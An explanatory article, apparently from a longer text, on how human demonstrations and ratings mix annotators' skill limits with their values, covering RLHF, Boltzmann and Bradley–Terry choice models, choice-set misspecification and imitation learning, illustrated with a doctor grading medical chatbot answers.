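# Human feedback that reflects what an annotator can do rather than what they judge good

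## Doing a task and judging it: two kinds of feedback

In machine learning, people give a system feedback so that it can learn what they want from it. They can do the task themselves, for example by writing an answer or driving a route, or they can judge work that already exists. How someone does a task depends on their skill and knowledge as well as their values, while a judgment can, in favourable cases, depend almost entirely on their values. A training method that ignores this difference will treat the limits of people's ability as part of what they want.

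A family doctor is writing answers to help train a medical chatbot. A patient writes that his ankle has been swollen since he started amlodipine, a common blood-pressure tablet. She replies that the drug often causes swelling, that raising the leg helps and that he should book a review. She then grades several other answers to the same question. One begins with questions about whether the swelling is in one leg or both and whether he is short of breath, because a blood clot or heart failure can cause similar swelling. She had not thought to ask these questions, but she sees at once that this answer is better than her own and gives it the top mark.

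An annotator's written answer can contain only what she knows, remembers and manages to put into words at the time, but she can give a high grade to an answer better than any she could have written. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi et al., 2021) compares a person who gives evaluative feedback to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful comments. Doctors did both jobs on a large scale in the comparison behind OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Some wrote answers, and a separate panel of doctors rated a model's answers higher than those.

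### Policies, rewards and returns

The terms for separating ability from values come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much reward as it can. A policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, for what to do in each situation. It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In the consultation, $s$ is the conversation so far and $a$ is the next message. The doctor also has a policy, which is whatever she tends to do given her training, her habits and the length of her queue.

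A reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each action in each situation to represent how much that action is wanted. Roughly, the reward function should represent the doctor's values, while her policy reflects her abilities.

Since a consultation runs over several messages, what matters is the total, which is known as the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $t$ counts the steps from 0 to the last step $T$, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than early ones. The action value is the return to expect from one particular action, given some policy for everything that comes after it:

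$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen when policy $\pi$ chooses all the actions after the first. The advantage is the gap between that figure and the average result of following the policy from the start:

$$A^{\pi}(s, a) = Q^{\pi}(s, a) - V^{\pi}(s), \qquad V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s, a)$$

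$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of the situation: each action's value, weighted by how often the policy takes that action.

The superscript $\pi$ matters a good deal. Suppose that reassuring the patient and closing the conversation is worth 6, whoever does it. Asking whether one leg or both are swollen is worth 8 if the doctor knows what to do with the reply, but only 5 if they do not, since the question then takes time without helping. For a doctor who can use the reply and asks half the time, the value of the situation is 7 and asking has an advantage of +1. For a doctor who cannot use the reply but asks just as often, the value is 5.5 and asking has an advantage of −0.5. The two doctors have the same reward function, but asking is a good move for one and a bad move for the other because they differ in what they can do next.

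### Models of human choice

A system that learns from people sees their choices and has to work back to a reward function. For this it needs an assumption about how the one produces the other, and the usual assumption is the Boltzmann model:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The choice set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the options the person could have chosen, $c$ is the one they chose, and $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that $c$ stands for. The sum in the denominator runs over every option $c'$ in $\mathcal{C}$. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, they pick the better one 73 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95 per cent at $\beta = 3$.

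Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this formula covers many kinds of behaviour, from demonstrations and comparisons to switching a robot off. The cases differ mainly in the choice set and the behaviour that each option stands for. When somebody compares two recordings of a robot, the set contains only those two, and everyone can see both. When somebody gives a demonstration, the set is implicit, and the standard assumption is that it contains every possible course of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues warn that a set nobody observes is easy to get wrong. In the doctor's case, the better answer never occurred to her, so it was not among her options, and the fact that she wrote something else is no evidence of how she would rank the two.

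With exactly two options the Boltzmann model becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the standard account of comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$, and $r(y_1)$ and $r(y_2)$ are the rewards of the two outputs. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference $z$ into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter $\beta$ is included in the scale of the rewards.

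Both models are still in common use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the Boltzmann rule to demonstrations and treats corrections as a kind of comparison. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), which learns one reward function from several kinds of feedback, uses Bradley–Terry for comparisons. For demonstrations, it uses a Boltzmann model with the optimal action value in place of the reward. This is the value of an action assuming that every later action is optimal. The assumption is harmless for an expert, but for the doctor who cannot use the patient's reply, it sets the value of asking at 8 when the value is 5 given what she can do. The model can then explain her sensible decision not to ask only as a mistake or as a sign that she dislikes asking.

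### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of language models commonly use both the answers people write and their judgments of answers in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the version that became a template in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who both wrote and ranked answers.

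The procedure has three steps. First, the contractors wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to reproduce them. Supervised learning on demonstrated actions is called behavioural cloning, though for language models people usually call it supervised fine-tuning.

Next, for some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from the models, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs for each prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs, that is, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The fitting minimises

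$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, $r_\theta$ the reward model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all the ranked pairs. This is Bradley–Terry again: the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the choices that people in fact made.

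In the last step the language model practises on fresh prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $y$ is an answer it produces, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is the fine-tuned model from the first step. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over prompts and answers. The second term is a penalty for drift. If the new model has become ten times as likely as the reference to give some answer, that answer loses about $2.3\lambda$ from its score, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much this hurts. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a model that chases a learned score too hard finds answers that score well and are not good. (Their preferred variant also rewards the model for continuing to predict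 ordinary text.)

The contractors' abilities therefore affect the final model twice, first through the answers they wrote and then through a penalty that keeps the model close to an imitation of those answers. Their judgments affect it through the reward model. Before the last step, the researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score means that the reward model rates an answer above the contractors' average demonstration.

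Raters, including those who had supplied no training data, preferred the final models to the one trained on demonstrations alone. This suggests that the rankings contained information that the demonstrations lacked, although the ranking step also used far more prompts. The rankings were noisy, with any two of the training contractors agreeing on about 73 per cent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish between disagreements caused by different values, different knowledge or lapses of attention.

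### Instruction, evaluation and the fixed-values test

Reinforcement learning textbooks make a related distinction between instructive and evaluative feedback. Instructive feedback gives the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. Evaluative feedback rates the learner's action but doesn't show whether a better one existed. A learner with only evaluative feedback therefore has to try different actions to find out which ones score well, while a learner with instructive feedback can copy the correct action.

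*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and draws a similar distinction, classifying feedback partly by what the person intends. People evaluate with ratings and comparisons, instruct with demonstrations and corrections, and describe with rules or principles. This classification concerns the form of the feedback and leaves open whether the "correct action" really is correct, which much of the literature assumes. For example, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) generally treats demonstrations as optimal for the person's own internal reward function. But the doctor's reply about the ankle was not optimal by her own standards, as her grading showed a few minutes later.

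Another test of the feedback's source is whether it would change if the annotator had different skill or knowledge but the same values. Let $F(v, k)$ be the feedback that a person with values $v$ and competence $k$ would give in some case. If $F(v, k)$ differs from $F(v, k')$ for some other level of competence $k'$, the feedback is policy-derived in that case.

Nobody can run the test perfectly, since a year of cardiology training may well change what a doctor cares about as well as what she knows. Giving her a reference book comes closer, because it can change her answer within hours and is unlikely to change her values.

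| Feedback | What the annotator supplies | Textbook kind | Does it change with skill or knowledge, values held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete answer | Instructive | Yes, on any task the annotator has not mastered |
| Correction | An edited version of someone else's answer | Instructive | Yes for the content of the edit, less for the verdict that it is an improvement |
| Rating | A score for one answer | Evaluative | Where the annotator misses a fault or a merit, or where their standard shifts |
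| Comparison | A choice between answers | Evaluative | Where telling the answers apart takes knowledge the annotator lacks |
| Written grading criteria | A list of what a good answer contains | Neither; descriptive | In part: people can demand what they cannot do, but cannot list what they have never heard of |

Corrections are hard to classify because what they show depends on how the learner interprets them. Suppose the doctor adds a line about breathlessness to a chatbot's draft. In the formalism of Jeon and colleagues, a learner can treat the correction as her choice from all possible edits, which assumes that no better edit existed. It can also treat the correction as a comparison between the draft and the edited version. The second interpretation assumes much less about her ability, and it still holds if she overlooked the clot.

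Written criteria have their own row because developers now rely on them. OpenAI has physicians review a model's answers and turns their comments into rubrics for scoring later ones. Someone can write a rubric item such as "asks about warning signs" as long as she knows that warning signs matter, even if she doesn't always remember to ask about them herself.

### Where ratings fail the test

Grades also depend on what the annotator knows, not only on what she values. One of the answers the doctor is grading recommends a water tablet for the swelling. Water tablets do little good here because amlodipine causes swelling by making fluid seep out of small blood vessels, not by making the body retain too much fluid. If she doesn't know this, she will think the answer is competent and give it a high mark. Learning it would lower her mark without changing her values, so on this point her grade is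 as policy-derived as an answer she might have written herself.

Ratings, unlike comparisons, can also shift when an annotator's standards change. Baur and colleagues model a rating as a noisy impression of quality that falls into one of several bands, whose boundaries may be unevenly spaced. A doctor who improves may well start to expect more, and give a three to an answer she would once have given a four out of five. Her ranking of the answers has not changed, but a learner that takes the ratings at face value would infer that every answer had become worse.

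A rater's grade can also depend on what she expects to happen next. If the doctor grades a single message, such as the question about one leg or both, she has to imagine how the conversation continues. If she imagines continuing it herself, her grade will follow the action value under her own policy, and it will be low if she could not use the reply. Raters also respond to the learner's policy. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found that whether people praised or scolded the same step tended to depend on how the learner had behaved before.

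Demonstrations sometimes pass the test. When the doctor tells a patient plainly that his illness is incurable, she could as easily have been vague, so her choice doesn't come from a lack of skill, and more training probably wouldn't change it. The test therefore applies case by case, and the result for a whole body of feedback is a proportion. If a month with a good reference book would change the substance of 40 in every 100 answers the doctor writes and 5 in every 100 comparisons she makes, both sets of data are partly policy-derived, the answers far more than the comparisons. The figures would differ for another doctor, and they might even reverse for another kind of question.

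Annotators can sometimes say where their own limits lie. Metz and colleagues include such remarks in their framework as meta-level feedback, giving the example of a person who warns a household robot that their poor eyesight makes small objects hard to tell apart. The warning contains no reward information, but the learner can use it to decide which of the person's other judgements to trust less. Such feedback doesn't help in the water tablet case, because the doctor doesn't know there is anything to warn about.

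## How limits of skill become errors in a learned reward

Suppose there are three possible answers to the message about the swollen ankle. Answer A includes the questions about the leg and about breathlessness that the doctor had not thought of. Answer B is her usual reply. Answer C is only an instruction to book an appointment. By her own values, A is worth 3, B 2 and C 0. She recognises A as the best when she sees it, but she cannot write it herself.

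When she writes, then, her choice set contains only B and C. Under the Boltzmann model with a rationality parameter of 1, the chance that she writes B is

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88$$

In 100 demonstrations she writes B about 88 times, C about 12 times and A never.

A learner can infer rewards from these counts. With a rationality parameter of 1, the difference between two options' rewards equals the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. The learner therefore correctly places B $\ln(88/12) \approx 2$ above C. If it assumes that A was also available, the best fit to A's count of zero is a reward of minus infinity. A common fix is to add one imaginary A to the counts. The estimate for A is then $\ln(1/88) \approx -4.5$ relative to B, which puts A 2.5 below C, although its true reward is 1 above B's.

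More demonstrations make the error larger. With the same single imaginary A, the estimate is 6.8 below B after 1,000 demonstrations and 9.1 below after 10,000. Assuming that the doctor is less rational doesn't help either. If A were available and worth 3, she would write it about 71% of the time, and even a person choosing at random would write it a third of the time. As long as the learner's model treats A as certainly available to her, only a low reward can explain why she never wrote it.

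Comparisons avoid the problem because the learner has access to the choice set. If it shows the annotator the answers in pairs, she prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time and B to C 88 per cent of the time. The log-odds are about 1 and 2, so with C fixed at 0, the learner recovers values of 3 for A and 2 for B.

The learner could also keep the demonstrations and use the true choice set. It would then rank B and C correctly but learn nothing about A, so its estimate of A's reward would still come from its prior assumptions.

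### Every kind of feedback is a choice from some set

The example uses demonstrations, but the same mistake can happen with other feedback. In reward-rational choice, the general account by Jeon and colleagues, a grounding function maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. For demonstrations and comparisons, the options are already pieces of behaviour, so the function leaves them unchanged. When somebody can switch off a robot, however, the options are to press the button or leave it alone. Pressing stands for the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the path the robot was about to complete. One press therefore works like a comparison between two paths.

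Jeon and colleagues also treat a hand-written reward function as a choice. The choice set contains the reward functions the designer might have written, and the grounding function maps each to the behaviour it produces in training. Even the state of a room can count as a choice. If a carpet is pristine even though people could have taken a short cut across it, they probably wanted to keep off it.

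From any such choice $c$, the learner updates its beliefs about the reward function $r$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c, \mathcal{C}) \propto P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C})\, P(r)$$

Here $P(r)$ is the learner's prior belief about $r$. The choice set $\mathcal{C}$ appears in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, where every option the person did not take counts as one they passed over, even if the learner included it in $\mathcal{C}$ and the person never had it. For example, somebody may leave a robot running because they cannot reach the off button, and a designer may write a crude reward function because they do not know how to write a better one.

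Steinhardt and Evans pointed out this risk in a 2017 essay on using a wrong model of the person in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. If the learner wrongly assumes someone can take an action, it may infer that they place a high value on not taking it.

### Harmless and severe mistakes about the set

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

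To find out which mistakes matter most, Freedman and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid worlds, where a route could cross lava on its way to a goal worth 2. The simulated person picked the best route in their own choice set. A robot then inferred the reward function using a different set and planned its own route. Regret here means the return that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true set, so it can be negative if a mistake happens to help. Each class of mistake had 24 trials. (The class labels have nothing to do with the doctor's answers A and B.)

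| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Lacks some real options and includes some false ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Too large | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Lacks some real options and includes some false ones | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best option, mistakes about the rest of the set made almost no difference on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret for A1 and A2 together is exactly zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped and the person would make the same choice from either set. Swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel. Individual cases can still go badly. The median regret was zero in every class, so a minority of cases produced the averages, and the highest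 regret in B3 was 24.7.

The doctor's case belongs to B2. The set of answers the learner assumes she chose from includes everything she can write, so it includes C, which is worse than her usual choice, B. The learner therefore at least ranks B above C. In B3 even this can fail. Suppose she always takes the better of her two options, B and C, but the learner assumes she was choosing between A and B. She writes B every time, so the learner concludes that B is better than A, which is the opposite of the truth. The same thing happened in the grid worlds. One simulated person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared that route only with shorter routes that had less lava, and inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava.

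A learner can sometimes detect this kind of mistake. If the doctor wrote C even once, the learner would observe a choice it had treated as impossible. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on a safe default.

For the remaining cases, they advise assuming a large choice set, because this makes B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, but the person's best attempt still spills three quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes the person could have moved the arm in any way will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, for a person who always picks their best option, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities can become certain of the wrong reward. A robot that underestimates them will at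 worst learn nothing. In the doctor's case, the most cautious learner would assume that B was the only answer she could have written, and so would learn nothing from it about what she values.

The two papers recommend different things partly because they compare different mistakes. Freedman and colleagues found that assuming too large a set of options is safer than assuming one that is wrong in both directions, while Jonnavittula and Losey compare a set that is too large with one that is too small. When the problem is lack of skill, the best option is out of the person's reach, and enlarging the assumed set can at best turn a B3 mistake into a B2 mistake. The case for underestimating the person's options therefore looks stronger for skill, although the evidence from real people is thin. In a study with ten students, Jonnavittula and Losey's robot, which compared each demonstration only with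 similar or simpler movements, recovered the intended task more accurately than a robot that assumed any movement was possible.

People reveal their limits slowly, because they are trying to show what they want and so avoid their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly reliable teacher ($\beta = 5$) with one good option and one bad one has at most a 29 per cent chance of showing the bad one at least once in 50 demonstrations.

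*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) suggests that even very mild mistakes in the model of how a person behaves can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. The analysis covers the whole model, not just the choice set.

### A ceiling, a dislike and a habit

Limits of skill can damage a trained system in different ways, and the remedies differ as well.

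The mildest result is a ceiling on performance. A system that copies the doctor writes B 88 times in 100 and C the other 12, for an average value of 1.76. A system that infers her rewards from the true choice set can do slightly better by always writing B, which is worth 2. Neither writes A, which is worth 3. However, nothing these systems have learned about her values is false, and adding comparisons later can raise the ceiling.

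The error is worse when the learner mistakes an annotator's inability to give an answer for a dislike of it, as it does when it scores A 2.5 below C. The damage may not show in ordinary use, because a system with these scores would write B, just as the doctor does. But if the system has to choose between A and C, it will pick C, which is worth 0, over A, which is worth 3. The learned reward also penalises any system that discovers A, so further training pushes the system away from the better answer.

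Limits on information and willpower can have the same effect. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. In another example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task that she cares about, and she leaves it until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran the inference with a standard model, which assumes that people act optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, the model was very confident that she did not care about the task. A model that allowed for procrastination never became confident that she did not care.

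The third error is to mistake a habit for a value. Suppose the doctor ends 95 replies in 100 with "take care" and the other 5 with "best wishes", but has no preference between them. The learner infers a gap of $\ln(95/5) \approx 2.9$, which is larger than the gap between a useful reply and telling the patient to book an appointment. The error comes from assuming that she chose a phrase for its worth, not from any lack of ability, since she could write either. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of somebody who keeps forgetting their passwords. A learner might infer from their keystrokes that they like resetting them. People can also bring habits to comparisons, which is the subject of a later section on raters who favour familiar answers.

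More data of the same kind does not fix any of these errors. The ceiling stays the same, the supposed dislike of A keeps growing, and the estimate for "take care" converges on 2.9.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from limits

The learner could try to correct for the doctor's limits by inferring them along with her values, but very different combinations of the two predict the same demonstrations. Each row of this table is a combination that predicts she writes B 88 times in 100 and C 12 times.

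| How she chooses | What A, B and C are worth to her | What a system should write for her |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the better of B and C; she cannot write A | 3, 2, 0 | A |
| Usually the best of all three | Extremely low, 2, 0 | B |
| Usually the worse of B and C; she cannot write A | −3, −2, 0 | C |
| By habit, whatever the answers are worth | Any values at all | Impossible to tell |

The third row looks absurd, but only because of what everybody already believes about doctors. The counts do not rule it out.

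Some researchers have a learner infer constraints as well as rewards. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely, where a constraint is behaviour that is forbidden or infeasible. Such a learner could find the first row of the table. But the demonstrations fit "she cannot write A" and "she would hate to write A" equally well, so the learner needs something beyond the demonstrations to decide between them. A system should also treat the two kinds of constraint differently, because it should respect a prohibition but has no reason to copy an inability.

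*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, knowledge, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

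The proof uses a planner $p$ that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Since $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$, the behaviour rules out no reward function. Watching the person in more situations helps with some other ambiguities in IRL but not with this one, because a planner can be irrational in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever a system acting on such an inference does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

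Scientists face this sort of problem constantly, since endless theories fit any set of data, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity fails here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. But once a program contains the policy, it takes only a few more lines to write one of these:

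- a planner that follows the policy regardless, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1

All three descriptions are close to the shortest possible, but they are useless. Under the planner that maximises immediate reward, everything the doctor does counts as exactly what she wants, including her failure to ask about the leg. A realistic account would have to specify which questions occur to her, when she is tired and what she was never taught, so it would be longer. Choosing the simplest description cannot even establish whether she wants good answers or bad ones, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs.

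Program length depends on the programming language, and the argument holds only in a language where these short additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic account is longer, pointing out that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. The one-line theorem does not depend on either assumption.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion with what he called the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. Christiano considered it wide open, even though the table removes every practical difficulty of collecting data.

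The table would even record how the doctor compares A with B, but nothing in it would mark that entry as better evidence of her values than the entries where she writes B. A learner would have to know that already. Better prediction does not help either, because a perfect model of the doctor predicts that she will write B. Such a model leads, in Christiano's words, "exactly to human mimicry and no farther." To do better than her, a system needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so the model of her errors matters most.

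Christiano allowed an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubted that the same would hold for designing a city or running a company. Medicine includes both kinds of task, since doctors make few errors in routine prescribing and many more in diagnosing rare diseases.

### Adding assumptions

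Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility of inference. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An example would be that a doctor's calm verdict on two finished answers reflects her values better than what she types in a hurry. Few people would dispute this, but observing what she types could not prove it, however much she typed.

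Another possible assumption is that the limit is temporary. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches someone still learning a task. In one version, they assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best, but they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. In another version, the person's estimates of the rewards become accurate over time, and the person follows the Boltzmann model throughout. Counting how often the person takes each action then also recovers how much better one action is than another. If the doctor learned to ask about the leg, the share of times she chose A would rise towards 71 in 100, and the reward learner would correct its estimate. If she never learned, the assumption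 would be false and the error would remain.

A learner can also learn from failed attempts. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that helps a person collect the items on a shopping list. The robot cannot see the list, and the person is unable to pick up some of the items. The robot estimates the list and the person's abilities together, treating ability as the chance that an attempted action succeeds. This worked better in simulations than a method with no model of ability, and it also earned higher rewards in tests with 28 people. A failed grab shows both that the person wanted the item and that they could not lift it. The doctor never tries to write A, so a learner has no failed attempt of hers to use.

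The section on inferring goals from demonstrators who fall short describes later methods that build in assumptions of these kinds.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

A learner can also use more than one kind of feedback. If each piece is independent once the reward function is given, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities together:

$$P(c_1, \ldots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

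Each choice $c_i$ has its own choice set $\mathcal{C}_i$ and can have its own rationality parameter. In simulations where the learner could pick the kind of feedback to request, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons later.

For the doctor, this works well if the sets are right. Suppose she gives 100 demonstrations and also compares A with B 100 times, preferring A in 73 of them. The demonstrations show how far B is above C and the comparisons show how far A is above B, so together they give 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. But if the learner still assumes that she could have written A, the best fit to all the data puts A about 0.45 below B. The comparisons make the error smaller, but she would have to make about 190 of them for every 100 demonstrations just to bring A level with B.

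Experiments on combined feedback have mostly not tested this. Baur and colleagues found that learning one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together worked better than using any one of them. They argue that each type gives incomplete information. A stop, for example, shows that behaviour had become unacceptable but not what would have been better. Metz and colleagues suggest that different types may carry different biases and so correct one another. However, both groups simulated the feedback, and Metz and colleagues took their demonstrations from the best available expert policies. When they made the feedback worse, they added random noise, which can average out, unlike the doctor's error of leaving out the same questions every time.

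Comparisons rest on an assumption as well, namely that she notices what separates the two answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward, $\beta$ is how much attention the person gives to that particular comparison, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a leaning towards the answer shown first. Xing proved that choices alone cannot in general separate the three. A result near 50–50 may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see.

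Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A's merit is easy to miss, so the doctor prefers A to B in only 55 of 100 comparisons and A to C in 73 of 100, while she prefers B to C in 88 of 100. Most of her choices are right for every pair. But when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first, with 133 wins to A's 128. Xing gives a similar example, and also found patterns that no single reward function can reproduce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of language models. Uneven attention would explain these patterns, though voters with different tastes could also produce them. Collecting more comparisons from the doctor under the same conditions would only make the learner more certain that B is best. To correct the ranking, she would need more time or help seeing why the question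 about the leg matters.

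## Imitation learning: copying an expert's skill and knowledge

Imitation learning trains a system to act as an expert acts. Its simplest form is behavioural cloning, the first step of RLHF. Cloning copies the doctor's behaviour, which results from both her values and her limits, so the system does not have to separate the two or work out what she values.

Cloning starts from $m$ recorded pairs, each made up of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the expert took in it. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy to minimise

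$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss is low when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. For a language model, the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and parts of words that the model produces one at a time.

This formula contains no reward. In the doctor's case, the loss is lowest for a policy that writes her usual reply, B, and the bare instruction to book an appointment, C, as often as she does. If 10 per cent of the policy's probability moves from these two answers, in proportion, to the better answer A, the average value rises from 1.76 to 1.88, and the loss rises by $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. If the same 10 per cent goes instead to a dangerous answer worth −10, the average value falls to 0.58, but the loss again rises by 0.105. The loss also does not depend on how much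 a mistake matters. If a policy gives the expert's next word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is the same whether it is part of a greeting or a dose.

Cloning can still work well, because a policy that behaves almost exactly like a good expert earns almost the same reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap in average reward is at most the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. A nearly perfect copy of the doctor therefore cannot be much worse or much better than she is.

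### The ceiling in Go

The board game Go was an early test of this limit. In 2015 and 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion and then Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Its developers had first trained a network to copy human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network chose the same move as the human player in 57 per cent of the test positions. The developers then improved it with reinforcement learning.

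The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games (DeepMind, 2017). It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a second network of the same design on human moves. This network played better at first, and it was better at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

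A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm but started with human games and some hand-designed inputs, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games. The comparison with the network trained only on human moves is cleaner, and it shows that a network can copy human play more accurately and still play worse.

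AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position and outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and a number $v$ that predicts the winner. A search program uses the network to look ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations, which gives a new set of move probabilities $q(a)$. The program plays a move from $q$ and continues to the end of the game, where the result $z$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

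$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_{a} q(a) \log p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term improves the prediction of the winner, and the last, weighted by a constant $c$, keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The middle term is the cloning loss again, with the search program as the expert. The search usually chooses stronger moves than the network alone, so the network is copying a better player than itself. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the process repeats. Cloning therefore has a ceiling only when the expert's skill is fixed.

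This is possible in Go because the rules determine who wins every game, but there is no similar rule for scoring a reply about a swollen ankle.

### Reasoning without human examples

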